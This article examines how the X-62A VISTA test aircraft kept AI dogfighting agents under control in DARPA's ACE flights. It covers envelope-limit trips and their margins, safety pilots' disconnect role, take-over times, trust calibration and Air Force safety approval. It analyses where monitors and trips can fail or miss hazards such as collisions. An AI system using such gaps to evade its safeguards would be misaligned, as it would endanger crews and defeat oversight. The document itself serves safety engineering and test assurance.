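Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be getting worse before they slowly improve. He called the experience "disconcerting", but said the trips protect the aircraft very well.

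One would expect the delay he describes, because disconnecting the agent removes its commands immediately but not the motion they have already produced. Suppose the aircraft is at 7 g when the normal control laws take over, and the excess over 1 g shrinks by 63 percent every half second. The pilot still feels 3.2 g after half a second and 1.8 g after a second. Meanwhile the nose keeps moving, and a jet that was steeply banked and pointing at the ground is still in that position.

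### Why the experimental envelope is smaller

In 2001, the load limits with the VSS engaged were +6.8 and −2.44 g, while an ordinary F-16 can reach 9 g. The briefing's chart of the envelope also marks an angle of attack of 16 degrees and calibrated airspeeds (instrument readings corrected for known errors) of 440, 550 and 800 knots. The 800-knot line is probably the ordinary F-16's limit, so the VSS limit would be either 440 or 550 knots.

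Hobbs and colleagues explain that the envelope is smaller to leave the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft if a test crosses a boundary. If the trip were set at the aircraft's own limit, the aircraft would already be past that limit by the time the controls disengaged.

The F-16's designers had used the same reasoning for angle of attack. According to the speaker at the Flight Test Safety Committee event, they wanted to keep the aircraft from departing in yaw, or swinging sideways out of control. The danger point was about 29 degrees, so they set the ordinary limiter at 25.2. The 16-degree line is probably the VSS limit. If so, an experimental control law would be cut off about nine degrees below the ordinary limiter.

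The smaller envelope makes the aircraft a weaker fighter. By the turn formula given earlier, an aircraft at 400 knots takes 7.4 seconds to reverse direction at 9 g and 9.8 seconds at 6.8 g. An opponent that was allowed to use the F-16's full envelope, and had enough energy to do so, would turn a third faster.

No public source says whether these exact limits applied to the ACE flights. They may well have been similar, since the upgrade did not change the core of the trip system, but a test plan can set tighter ones. One cockpit display in the 2001 briefing shows a configuration labeled with load limits of +6 and −2 g, which are within the VSS limits.

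### How much margin a limit needs

The required margin depends on how fast the agent approaches the limit and how long the aircraft takes to react. If the load factor is rising at *r* g per second, the monitor takes *t*ₘ seconds to detect the problem and disconnect the agent, and the actuators and airframe take another *t*ₐ seconds to stop the rise, then the margin is

*m* = *r*(*t*ₘ + *t*ₐ).

Here is an example with invented numbers. An agent pulls so hard that the load rises at 5 g per second. The monitor takes 0.05 seconds to react, and the actuators and airframe take a further 0.25 seconds to respond. The load therefore rises by another 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 g after crossing the trip limit. If the aircraft must never exceed 9 g, the trip limit can't be set above 7.5 g.

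A trip at 6.8 g leaves a margin of 2.2 g. At the same rate of pull, that would cover a total delay of 0.44 seconds. With the delay fixed at 0.30 seconds, it would cover a pull of about 7.3 g per second. The formula slightly overestimates the rise after the trip, because the rise slows down before it stops, so the error is on the safe side.

The rate itself depends on what the agent has asked for. In the model that Singletary and colleagues used, the load factor moves toward the requested value at a rate of

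(requested load − current load) / τ,

where τ is a time constant that describes how sluggish the aircraft is. Taking τ as 0.4 seconds, again for illustration, an agent that requests 8.8 g passes through 6.8 at 5 g per second. An agent that requests 7 g passes through it at only 0.5, and the same 0.30-second delay then adds at most 0.15 g.

It therefore helps to cap the request before it reaches the VSS. In this model, an agent whose requests can't exceed 6 g never trips a 6.8 g limit. In one of the 2024 flights, however, the software held the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard and asked for far more, yet the load measured on the aircraft exceeded those limits by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to actuators that behave in more complicated ways than their model assumed.

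The cap on requests must be far enough below the trip that ordinary overshoot doesn't trigger it, and the trip must be far enough below what the aircraft can withstand. If the limits on the 2001 display worked as such a cap, they left 0.8 g between the cap and the trip on the positive side and 0.44 g on the negative side.

### How the protection can fail

A limit can be too wide even when every part of the system works as designed. In the example above, moving the trip from 7.5 to 8.5 g would let the aircraft reach 10 g. Slow pulls would not reveal the mistake, because the aircraft overshoots more when it pulls faster. An agent may also pull faster than the human pilots whose flying made people trust the limit. Engineers therefore need to test a limit against the fastest command the agent can send, not just the fastest it has sent so far.

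Sensor errors can also affect the trip. A sensor that reads low delays it, and one that reads high causes an unnecessary trip. Redundancy helps with faults in single sensors. The 2001 equipment layout shows pairs of accelerometers and rate gyros for the VSS, and a set of four gyros belonging to the F-16. When two sensors disagree, the computer can detect a fault but can't identify which sensor has it. With four, it can discard the reading that doesn't match the others. But if an engineer enters a limit incorrectly, all four channels will enforce it, even when they are working properly.

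It also helps to measure the g-load directly. If the airspeed reading is 10 percent too low, then by the pitch-rate formula above, a request for 4 g from level flight would produce about 4.3 g. A monitor that checked only the request would not detect the excess, which an accelerometer would measure.

A trip can disconnect the agent as intended and still leave the aircraft in a steep dive. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots loses about 480 feet every second. If the safety pilot takes two seconds to take over and then pulls out at a steady 4 g, with the wings already level and the speed constant, the jet loses roughly 2,300 feet between the disconnect and level flight. From a 60-degree dive it loses about 3,350 feet, and rolling upright first would add more. The 10,000-foot floor that Shield AI describes leaves room for this recovery, but a floor a few thousand feet above the ground might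 not.

The VISTA team could also trip the controls before the attitude became that bad. Chris Cotting of the Test Pilot School said in *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system*, an article from before the upgrade, that the trips also acted when the aircraft reached "an attitude we're uncomfortable with". Such a limit is awkward to set for a dogfight, where steep dives and inverted flight are normal.

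Needless trips are a less dangerous failure, but they can ruin a test program. Every trip ends the test point, and the crew has to set up the fight again. Hobbs and colleagues left open how much buffer a design needs to keep this from happening too often. Making the monitor less sensitive also delays the trips that are needed. If a monitor takes 50 readings a second and trips after three consecutive readings over the limit instead of one, it trips 0.04 seconds later. When the load is rising at 5 g per second, that delay uses up 0.2 g of margin.

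Another remedy is to train the agent to stay clear of the limits. Hobbs and colleagues suggest ending a training run whenever the simulated aircraft would have tripped, so that the agent loses any reward it might have earned afterwards. This works only if the simulator trips when the aircraft would. Because simulation differs from flight, an agent that learned to fly just below a limit in the simulator may cross it in the air.

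Finally, limiting some quantities can leave others unprotected. A long 4 g turn, for example, can stay within the load limit and still leave a fighter slow, with little ability to maneuver. Singletary and colleagues report rapid losses of speed in some of the 2024 tests. Their software limited load factor, height and position but did not control the throttle, and they suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch.

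### Hazards outside the envelope

The monitored variables that Hobbs and colleagues list all describe the aircraft's own state, not its surroundings, so two jets could fly straight at each other without causing a trip. Nor would a trip stop a jet from leaving its airspace or flying into the turbulent wake of the aircraft it was chasing. The list also omits height above the ground.

The distance at which it is too late to avoid the other aircraft depends on where both aircraft are going, so adding a minimum distance as one more limit would not be enough. An F-16 that went instantly from level flight to a 6 g pull would be only about 80 feet from its original path after one second, and about 320 feet after two. In reality the g takes time to build, so the aircraft moves even less. A useful monitor would have to predict the paths of both aircraft and act several seconds before they met. It would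 also depend on position data from the other aircraft, which can arrive late, be wrong or stop arriving. Hobbs and colleagues include all three problems in their analysis.

Was anything of this kind running in ACE? The public record doesn't settle it, but the evidence points away from an automatic trip based on distance:

- In Hobbs and colleagues' plan, which they published before the ACE flights, the VSS protects only the envelope. A separate system would have prevented collisions and kept the jet inside its airspace, with the safety pilot as backup.
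- They also describe an earlier test on the same aircraft, Have Raider, in which a conventional controller flew the jet into formation. It carried an automatic collision-avoidance system, but that system only recorded when it would have acted. Preventing a collision was mainly the safety pilot's job.
- *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a collision-avoidance filter on a neural-network controller, using a model of the X-62A built from flight data. The filter prevented collisions, but only in simulation.
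- Singletary and colleagues, who flew on the upgraded jet a year after the dogfight, list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work for their own software.

The ACE team could still have had such a monitor. A separation check could be among the more than 200 limits, or the team could have put one in SACS or on the ground. But The Air Current reports that the core of the trip system did not change, and that system dates from when its task was to protect the aircraft from bad control laws.

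The gap mattered less in the December 2022 flights because the X-62A couldn't collide with a simulated opponent. It became very important in September 2023, when the opponent was a real F-16. Shield AI calls the 1,000-foot minimum separation "knock-it-off", which suggests that people were meant to enforce it. Unless there was a monitor that nobody has described, keeping the two jets apart depended on the agent's training and on the people watching the fight.

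## What the safety pilots do

The X-62A carries two people whenever an experimental agent flies it. A member of the Test Pilot School's staff says in PBS's *AI in Military Aviation* that one is a safety pilot, who is one of the school's most skilled instructors, and the other is a system operator, who runs the autonomy equipment. The safety pilot sits in the back.

### The two seats

Pilots usually command a two-seat fighter from the front, but VISTA's pilot in command sits in the rear cockpit because the front seat was for the person trying out the imitated aircraft. In their 2001 briefing, Thurling and Landers say the rear pilot has "all primary aircraft controls". They call the person in front the "customer", who has minimal responsibility for the F-16 itself. The customer's sticks, whose feel a computer could vary, sent inputs to the VSS, so they presumably did nothing once the VSS was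 off.

The arrangement seems to have held for ACE. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) reports that an F-16 instructor pilot with special VISTA training sits in the rear seat, and that only three people were qualified for the job. Anyone who can pass a flight physical may sit in front. Neither account of the ACE crews uses the phrase "pilot in command", but someone who needs no pilot training to sit in front can't be in charge of the jet.

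Accounts differ on who that second person was. Breaking Defense describes a flight engineer or someone overseeing the autonomy, while Defense News reports two pilots aboard, monitoring the systems and switching between agents. Both may be right, since Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says in the PBS program that the front-seater can be an engineer, but that once the system is working well the school puts a fighter pilot there to judge how the agent is doing. He says his own job in the back is still to "turn the system off and then fly the F-16".

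### Engaging and disconnecting the agent

Breaking Defense and PBS between them give the sequence of a test flight:

1. The safety pilot flies the jet to the planned altitude and speed.
2. The front-seater loads a set of simulated flight controls into the VSS, and the pilot engages it. The team simulates an F-16 even when the F-16 is the aircraft under test, which removes the quirks of this particular jet.
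3. The front-seater starts the data recording, selects the test point and uses a tablet to load an agent into SACS.
4. The control room clears the crew to maneuver. One press of a button gives the agent control.
5. The point ends when the agent has finished the maneuver, when a safety trip disengages it or when the pilot stops it. The crew then resets the VSS and sets up the next point.
6. Before landing, the crew turns off the simulation so that the pilot lands an ordinary F-16.

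Switching agents in flight only requires selecting another one. Johns Hopkins APL built a software framework for the X-62A that makes it easier to integrate several agent designs. The agents don't learn in the air, so their networks stay fixed during a flight, but the crew may fly with a different agent at the next test point. According to Defense News, the team sometimes uploaded revised software while the jet was flying.

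The safety pilot can shut off the agent and the simulation at any moment, which returns the jet to its normal F-16 controls, as a trip does. Kohler calls this ability "independent", which it must be because a disconnect that relied on the agent would be useless if the agent were faulty.

Engineers in the control room watch the flight data for maneuvers that are too abrupt or aggressive, so the crew can look outside and assess the agent. Both the engineers and the crew can call a stop.

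### What a pilot adds to the safety trips

The trips protect the X-62A against hazards from its own motion, but as far as anyone has described them, they don't account for what is around it. The safety pilot does, and can see when the F-16 has drifted out of the position assumed in the plan or when its pilot seems to have lost sight of the X-62A.

The inputs that Search describes for ACE agents cover the jet and its opponent, but not weather or other aircraft. An agent with no information about clouds would follow its opponent into one, where the two crews would lose sight of each other. It also would not detect a third aircraft that entered the airspace. One expert in the PBS program gives a thunderstorm as an example of a situation outside a system's training, where the system becomes unreliable and does not adapt as a human would.

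A pilot can also object to behavior that breaks no limit. In the clearest known case, Shield AI's agent closed too fast for a gun shot. Another speaker on the program says an agent could look good by every measure the engineers had and then get into a position in the air that they had not prepared for. A monitor can't catch that kind of fault because it only checks limits that someone has thought to set.

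### Where pilots are weak

People are poor at monitoring a machine that almost never fails. Their attention drifts, and when the machine does fail, they have to work out what is happening before they can respond. As the agents improved, the safety pilots had less to do, and according to the Air Force, they never had to take over during the dogfights. An agent flew one test point at a time and the pilot had to set up the next one, which probably helped him stay alert.

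Safety pilots have a harder time knowing whether a strange maneuver is a mistake. Aerospace America describes an example from Have Remy, a 2025 project in which agents flew the X-62A to dodge simulated missiles. To turn left, a pilot would bank left and pull, but one agent banked right and pushed. This threw the crew up against their straps in negative g, and the long outside turn became a dive. 1st Lt. James Wang, who flew in the front seat during the project, recalled "floating out of [the] seat".

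The outside turn could have been a useful tactic, but there was reason to suspect a fault. If the 2001 load limits still applied, the jet could pull 6.8 g but push only to −2.44 g, so at its limit an outside turn would be about a third as fast as an ordinary one. Still, a missile may have trouble with a movement that no pilot would make, and the purpose of the test was to find out what agents do. Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents sometimes did things he didn't recognize as traditional missile evasion.

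Safety pilots will ruin the test if they disconnect the agent at every surprise, but waiting to see how a maneuver turns out leaves less time to intervene. Experience with the agent helps less than it would with a human student, because the same request can produce different results, Col. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, told Prince in *The AI Test Force*.

### Reading the 1,200 miles per hour

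How much time a safety pilot has depends on the jets' distance and speed. The most quoted figures for the September 2023 dogfights come from Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, who said in a DARPA video that "we got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour" (quoted in The War Zone, *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*). The 1,200 miles per hour could be the speed of one jet or the rate at which the two jets approached each other. Defense News and The Washington Times (2024) both took it as the jets' own speed.

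The aircraft's limits make that reading very unlikely. At 20,000 feet, 1,200 miles per hour is about Mach 1.7, or roughly 810 knots calibrated. The 2001 chart appears to limit the jet to 440 or 550 knots with the VSS engaged, and the agent can't fly with the VSS off. At 1,200 miles per hour, the jet would have to be at about 44,000 feet to bring its calibrated airspeed under 550 knots. Even at 6.8 g, its turning circle would be more than five miles across, far too wide for a dogfight.

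If 1,200 miles per hour is the closing speed, each jet was flying at about 600. At 20,000 feet that is about 400 knots calibrated airspeed, which is within both limits, and the turning circle at 6.8 g shrinks to 1.4 miles across. The Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024) gives a similar speed, more than 550 miles per hour, for an X-62A flight the following May.

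Valpiani gives 1,200 miles an hour as the jets' closing speed, describing "1,200 miles an hour of closure" in The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies Up Close*. PBS also reports that the two jets were "approaching each other" at that speed.

The sources are less consistent about distance. Valpiani mentioned 500 feet along with the closing speed, while Shield AI describes a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. He was explaining why dogfighting is a good test of trust, so he may have meant dogfights in general. The Los Angeles Times reports that the jets came within 1,000 feet of each other on the May 2024 flight.

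### The time to act

Two jets heading straight at each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, cover the last 2,000 feet between them in about 1.1 seconds and the last 1,000 in about 0.57.

Most measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from about 0.7 seconds to almost 20. A safety pilot should take over faster than most drivers, since he is trained for this and is already watching. But many of those drivers got an alarm, while a pilot whose agent turns toward another aircraft may get none and have to decide for himself that something is wrong.

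The disconnect switch is practically useless when the two aircraft are 2,000 feet apart on a collision course. Even if the safety pilot reacted in 0.7 seconds, he would have only about 0.4 seconds left, and an instant 6 g pull from level flight moves an F-16 only about 15 feet in that time, roughly half its wingspan. If he had no reaction time at all, he would still move the jet only about 100 feet before the two met.

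So the protection has to start much earlier. Suppose two jets are on a collision course and one of the pilots must open a 1,000-foot gap before they meet. Assume the evasive maneuver starts at full strength and accelerates the jet off its path at 5 g, as a 6 g pull from level flight does. Assume also that the safety pilot takes 2.7 seconds to act, which was the drivers' average, and that the F-16's pilot, who is already flying by hand, takes 1 second, which is only a guess.

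| Who maneuvers | Warning needed | Distance apart at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pilot alone | 6.2 s | 11,000 ft |
| F-16 pilot alone | 4.5 s | 8,000 ft |
| Both, in opposite directions | 4.2 s | 7,400 ft |

The pilot of the other aircraft is important to safety because he doesn't have to take over from an AI, and he can refuse a pass that looks wrong from the start. But the two pilots need to agree before the flight to go in different directions to avoid a collision, and which way each will go. If both pull up equally hard at the same moment, the gap between the aircraft doesn't widen.

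Safety pilots need planned separation because reflexes alone don't give them enough time to correct an agent's mistake. Suppose the jets are due to pass 2,000 feet apart, and the agent wrongly turns toward the F-16, accelerating sideways at 5 g. In 2.7 seconds the X-62A moves about 590 feet sideways. The safety pilot then takes over and turns away equally hard, but the jet moves another 590 feet before its sideways motion stops. At worst, the two jets pass about 830 feet apart, which breaks the 1,000-foot rule but avoids a collision. If the planned gap were only 1,000 feet, the same mistake could carry the X-62A across the other jet's path. This calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the time the pilot would need to roll the jet.

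It isn't public whether the ACE team planned its passes at 2,000 feet or found afterwards that the jets had come that close. Either way, Valpiani's assurance to Prince that the crew is "never really at risk" because of the system's boundaries is too strong for a nose-to-nose pass. It fits a fight against a simulated opponent much better.

### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE's trust research was mainly about the future mission commander, who has other work to do, rather than the safety pilot, whose job is to watch the agent. But both have to decide when to rely on the agent, and researchers tried to measure how people make that decision in their experiments.

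The company SoarTech led the first phase, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's flight laboratory, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. SoarTech's Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, borrows a definition of misplaced trust from earlier research. It compares the probability that the pilot would succeed at a task by hand, the probability that the agent would succeed, and the pilot's own estimate of the agent's probability:

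- Over-trust: the estimate is higher than the pilot's own chance, while the agent's real chance is lower.
- Under-trust: the estimate is lower than the pilot's own chance, while the agent's real chance is higher.

A pilot who would win 60 percent of a certain kind of fight over-trusts the agent if he believes it would win 70 percent when it would really win 50. If he believes it would win 55 percent when it would really win 20, his error is larger, but the definition doesn't count it as over-trust because he would still rightly choose to fly himself. This second error could matter a good deal for a safety pilot, because the agent is flying anyway and he may watch it less closely if he thinks it is fairly competent.

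It is hard to measure how much a pilot trusts an agent while he is busy. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight experiment in which nine pilots carried out a mission manager's task while an agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. Each pilot flew nine scenarios. The researchers recorded when pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and their mental workload, and compared these measures with the pilots' own reports of trust. They concluded that all three could serve as real-time indicators of trust.

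Researchers had not yet worked out whether the pilots' trust in the agents was appropriate. A pilot who often disconnects an agent may be too suspicious, or the agent may be bad. High workload is also hard to interpret, since a close fight may be demanding whoever is flying. Thompson (2022) set out to separate these influences in a master's thesis at Iowa, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, by examining how workload varied with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks.

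The L-29 jet trainers used in the Iowa research also limit what the results can show. According to *Automating Flight Control*, an online article about the program, the software only generated control inputs, which a safety pilot carried out. A test pilot who knows a colleague is working the controls risks less by looking away than he would if an agent were flying.

SoarTech also tried to adjust pilots' trust, using a virtual-reality cockpit. Its headset display showed whether the agent rated its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, gave the chance of winning within the next 30 seconds, and was meant to warn of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the first indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute reliably, and the turn warning was not fully working when pilots evaluated it. The agents reassessed the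 fight several times a second, so the display had to slow the changes enough for people to follow.

The turn warning is the idea most relevant to a safety pilot. If he knew that the agent was about to push into a dive, he could judge the plan before the jet started the maneuver, which might gain him a second or two. The warning would depend on the agent's ability to predict its own actions, and Taylor notes that not all agents supplied equivalent data.

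A later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), had a clearer result. Pilots flew live combat maneuvers with and without a system that helped them divide their attention. With the system, they did better at their other tasks, trusted the agents more and had a lower mental workload. However, the agents' control of the aircraft was only simulated, and higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the agents too little before.

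In January 2023 the Test Pilot School hosted a simulator event to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned, and DARPA planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. Unlike the L-29, the X-62A could carry pilots while an agent actually controlled the jet.

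## Getting permission to fly

None of the approval documents for the ACE flights is public, including the airworthiness approval for the upgraded X-62A, the test plan and the safety board's findings. The general rules are public, and a few people involved have described how the approvals worked. From these, we can infer what kind of case the test team had to make, but not exactly how the team made it.

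The safety-review rules also changed while the team was preparing to fly. The Air Force Test Center (2022), which oversees Edwards, issued a new edition on November 23, eight days before the first agent flight. The board had probably already met under the November 2018 edition. The 412th Test Wing (2023), which runs testing at Edwards, issued a supplement the following February. The new edition and the supplement were both in force for the dogfights that September, and the 412th Test Wing's *412TW Test Safety Handbook* still listed them in 2025.

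### The approvals in order

The Air Force's general procedure has five steps:

1. Airworthiness officials approve the modified aircraft.
2. The test team writes a test plan, which sets out what it wants to learn and how the crew will fly each test point.
3. Technical reviewers check that the plan's method is sound.
4. A safety review board examines the hazards and assigns a risk level, and a commander decides whether to accept the risk.
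5. Before each flight, the unit approves the test cards, which are the step-by-step instructions the crew will follow.

To assess airworthiness, engineers compare an aircraft with the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook for service aircraft that covers subjects from structures to flight software. An experimental aircraft is likely to miss some of these criteria. According to U.S. Air Force guidance, the program must then either resolve the hazard each shortfall creates or have an authorized official accept the remaining risk. Under U.S. Air Force instructions, the written assessment of a serious or high risk goes first to that official and then to the Technical Airworthiness Authority, who assesses the aircraft's airworthiness. It isn't public which criteria the X-62A missed or who accepted the risks.

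Thurling and Landers described in 2001 how a test plan was approved. The contractor, the Test Pilot School or Veridian could write it, and the school and Veridian had to approve it before it went to a technical board and then a safety board. The 2023 supplement keeps the two reviews in that order. Unless the wing combines them, safety reviewers don't receive the final draft until the technical review is signed. They are also told not to question the plan's technical adequacy. For example, a safety reviewer would ask what happens if the agent turns the wrong way in a dogfight, but would leave it to the technical reviewers to ask whether five dogfights are enough to tell a good agent from a lucky one.

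The safety board needs at least one technical reviewer and one with experience of flying similar tests. Its members must be independent, which the Air Force Test Center defines as having no vested interest in the test's success and no direct responsibility for writing the plan. The commander who will make the decision should normally stay away from the meeting to avoid influencing it. If the members can't agree on a risk level, the chair decides and records the disagreement, and a dissenting member can attach a comment for the commander to read.

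The risk level determines who can approve the test:

| Risk level | Meaning, after all precautions | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Equivalent to routine operations | Squadron commander |
| Low | Little or no more risk than normal operations | Squadron commander |
| Medium | More risk than normal | Group commander |
| High | Significant risk | Test Center commander, who may delegate to the wing commander |

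An officer in an equivalent post can sign in place of a squadron or group commander, and any commander can pass the decision up a level. The 96th Test Wing (2020), the Test Center's wing at Eglin in Florida, had already listed moving low-risk approvals from group to squadron commanders as one of its rule changes. So a squadron commander could probably have approved a low-risk test under either edition, though who signed for ACE is not public.

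Even after a low-risk test is approved, the squadron's director of operations, or someone at that level, still has to approve the test cards. Before takeoff, the team briefs the crew on the hazards, the precautions and the conditions for calling off the test. The Air Force Test Center describes the approved documents as "a contract" between the test team and the commander who accepted the risk.

### Approving the aircraft without proving the agent

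People involved in the flights have said that unproven agents could fly because the X-62A was suited to testing them. Valpiani, the school's commandant, told Prince that the aircraft could test "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly". Gray, the chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots" and credited the safety trips with protecting the aircraft.

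The reasoning behind run-time assurance applies to the whole test. A trip or the safety pilot can disconnect the agent whatever it commands, so reviewers have to examine the trips, the pilots and the limits on the test, but don't have to show the agent is correct.

The Air Force treats human pilots in a similar way, since an aircraft's airworthiness approval doesn't depend on who is flying it. Shield AI made this comparison when it told The Aviationist that its software takes over the aircrew's role, which allows "airworthiness certification of the aircraft separate from the autonomous pilot". But the Air Force trains and examines its human pilots before it trusts them with an aircraft, and approving the aircraft separately leaves open who would train and examine an agent. This question was less urgent on the X-62A because a safety pilot was on board.

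The argument depends on two conditions. The safeguards must be independent of the agent, and they must cover every hazard that matters.

Even when the agent and the monitor run on separate computers, they aren't fully independent, because the same bad data can mislead both. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design in which the aircraft sends the same data about its state to the agent, the envelope monitor and the crew. If the airspeed reading were too low, an agent trying to hold a certain speed would fly too fast, and a monitor using that reading might not notice. The safety pilot can also look out of the window, which the analysis relies on as a check on the instruments.

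The safeguards can also depend on each other. In the same design, the pilot's command to take over passes through the envelope monitor, so a fault in the monitor could block both the automatic trip and the pilot's disconnect. Hobbs and colleagues want the switch that chooses between agent and pilot to default to the pilot if it develops a fault or stops receiving commands. They also suggest two to four redundant paths for the pilot's control signal. It is unclear whether the X-62A has the same weakness, though in 2001 both kinds of disconnect went through one flight control computer.

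### From accident to requirement

A team needs a hazard analysis to find out whether the safeguards cover every hazard. The ACE team's analysis isn't public, but Hobbs and colleagues analyzed the same aircraft. They considered a hypothetical formation flight called Have Leash, in which the agent would follow a crewed lead aircraft and a filter would correct the agent's commands before they reached the controls.

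They used a method called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats an accident as a failure of control, since accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. For each command in the system, the analyst asks what would happen if it were sent at the wrong time, lasted too long, ended too soon, or was not sent when needed. The analyst also asks whether sending it at all could be dangerous in some circumstances.

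The analysis starts from five kinds of accident, which range from a death to a failure to achieve the test's goals, and traces them to six hazards. For an agent that steers toward the lead aircraft, the chain is:

1. **Accident:** Someone is killed or injured, or an aircraft is damaged or destroyed.
2. **Hazard:** The aircraft comes closer to another aircraft than the minimum separation allows.
3. **Unsafe control action:** The agent sends a command that would bring the two aircraft too close together.
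4. **Cause:** The agent's training did not take the safety constraints into account.
5. **Requirement:** Trainers must penalize the agent for breaking the constraints, or use a safety filter during training, or both.

Meeting this requirement would make the dangerous command less likely, but the agent could still send it. The analysis therefore turns to the filter, which is supposed to correct the command but may have the wrong position for the lead aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to check its inputs against earlier data and what the aircraft can do, and to alert the safety pilot if they are unreasonable.

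This check would catch sudden errors more easily than gradual ones. If the lead's reported position jumped by 500 feet in a tenth of a second, that would imply a speed of 5,000 feet per second, which is impossible for an F-16. But an error that grew by 20 feet per second could look like ordinary motion, and it would reach 600 feet after half a minute.

The safety pilot is the last protection, and he may act too late if he is distracted or has lost sight of the lead. Under the analysis, he should end the test if either lasts too long. To help him keep the lead in sight, the agent should stay at or below the lead's altitude when the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the X-62A's safety pilot would sit in front, but in ACE he sat in the back. A team reusing this rule would first have to check what the pilot could see from the back seat.

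The analysis divides the main flight hazards among the safeguards like this:

| Hazard | Safety trips | Proposed filter | Safety pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coming too close to another aircraft | No | Yes | Backup |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | No | Yes | Backup |
| Losing control of the aircraft | Yes, through the envelope limits | Not its purpose | Yes |
| Maneuvering too violently for the crew or structure | Yes, through the envelope limits | Not its purpose | Yes |
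| Staying in the lead's turbulent wake | No | No | Yes |

No such filter is known to have flown in ACE, so protection against the first two hazards depended mainly on the agent's training and the people watching the fight. Their job is also harder in a dogfight than it would have been in Have Leash, because a pilot in a dogfight tries to be unpredictable, whereas the lead aircraft in Have Leash was to fly planned maneuvers.

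At Edwards, a test team records each hazard on a form, along with its causes, its possible effect, the controls meant to prevent it and the corrective actions meant to stop it from turning into an accident. In a dogfight, keeping a minimum separation would be a control, and turning away in an agreed direction once the jets were too close would be a corrective action.

The Air Force Test Center also ranks ways of dealing with a hazard. The best is to design the test so that the hazard can't occur, followed by changing the test method, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and finally using procedures and training. The simulated opponent of December 2022 ranks highest because it made a collision with the opponent impossible. With a real F-16, planned separation and a gradual build-up were changes of method. The pilots' watch for a developing collision was mostly procedure and training, the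 lowest rank.

### What "low risk" meant

Gray told The Air Current that all the flight tests had been "low risk", which he explained as "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". This is close to the Test Center's definition. Flying a fighter is dangerous in itself, so he was not claiming that the flights were harmless. The rating also assumes all the precautions are in place, so it can't be used to judge how risky the same agent would be in an aircraft without trips or a safety pilot.

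The board rates a hazard by how bad the most credible outcome would be and how likely it is over the period the approval covers. A death or the loss of an aircraft counts as catastrophic. Under the 2022 rules, a catastrophic hazard is low risk only if its probability is below one in a million. It is medium risk between one in a million and one in a thousand, and high risk above that. The test as a whole can't be rated lower than its riskiest hazard.

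How much the agent's quality affects this rating depends on how reliable the safeguards are. As an invented example, suppose a test has 200 test points and the agent makes a potentially fatal mistake at one in every 100. The safeguards then have to deal with about two such mistakes.

If the mistakes are hard pulls and the trip system misses one in ten million, the chance of losing the aircraft is about two in ten million. That is low risk, and a better agent would make little practical difference. But if the mistakes are turns toward another aircraft and a safety pilot fails to correct one in 1,000, the chance of a collision is about two in 1,000, which is high risk. Unless the pilot corrected more of them, the agent would have to cut its mistakes by a factor of more than 2,000 to bring the rating down to low.

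So the case for flying an unproven agent is strong for the hazards that the trips guard against. It is much weaker for collisions, because no trip is known to prevent one, and the safety pilot might have reacted too late to avoid one in the nose-to-nose passes of September 2023.

The board may have rated those passes low-risk because it treated collision as a normal hazard of dogfighting. Boards rate only "test unique" hazards, those beyond an aircraft's normal operation. Fighter pilots routinely practice dogfights, with rules to keep them apart. If the separation rules and the build-up made an agent's fights no more dangerous than ordinary practice, the board could have decided that the test added no risk of collision.

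To make that decision, the board would have needed evidence that the agent would usually keep its distance, such as its record in simulation and on earlier flights. This is because the Air Force Test Center considers a normal hazard test unique if the test increases exposure to it, and also considers hazards from the first tests of a new system test unique.

The board may instead have rated collision as a test hazard but judged it extremely unlikely without calculating a probability. The rules allow this. The lowest category includes accidents "so unlikely to occur that it may be assumed" they won't happen, and the Test Center acknowledges that failure probabilities are difficult to calculate for new and unproven systems. Reviewers rely on engineering judgment and experience with similar tests, but no earlier test was quite like an AI dogfight against a crewed aircraft.

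Gray's account is therefore easy to accept for the December 2022 flights against simulated opponents. But the rating for the live dogfights must have depended partly on confidence in the agent, even though the agent was supposedly unproven.

### Changing the software between flights

Kohler reports 100,000 lines of "flight-critical" software changes, or about 4,800 for each of the 21 test flights. The flights took place in three test windows. Shield AI told The Aviationist that the team changed more than 30,000 lines in one four-week window, or about 1,500 per working day. If the total was close to 100,000, the other two windows averaged about 35,000 lines each, so the pace in that window was not unusual.

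These figures are a poor measure of how much the agents' behavior changed. They exclude the neural networks' parameters, which Shield AI counts separately, and retraining can change every parameter without changing a line of code. Many of the 100,000 lines may also have had no effect on how the aircraft flew, but nobody has published a breakdown.

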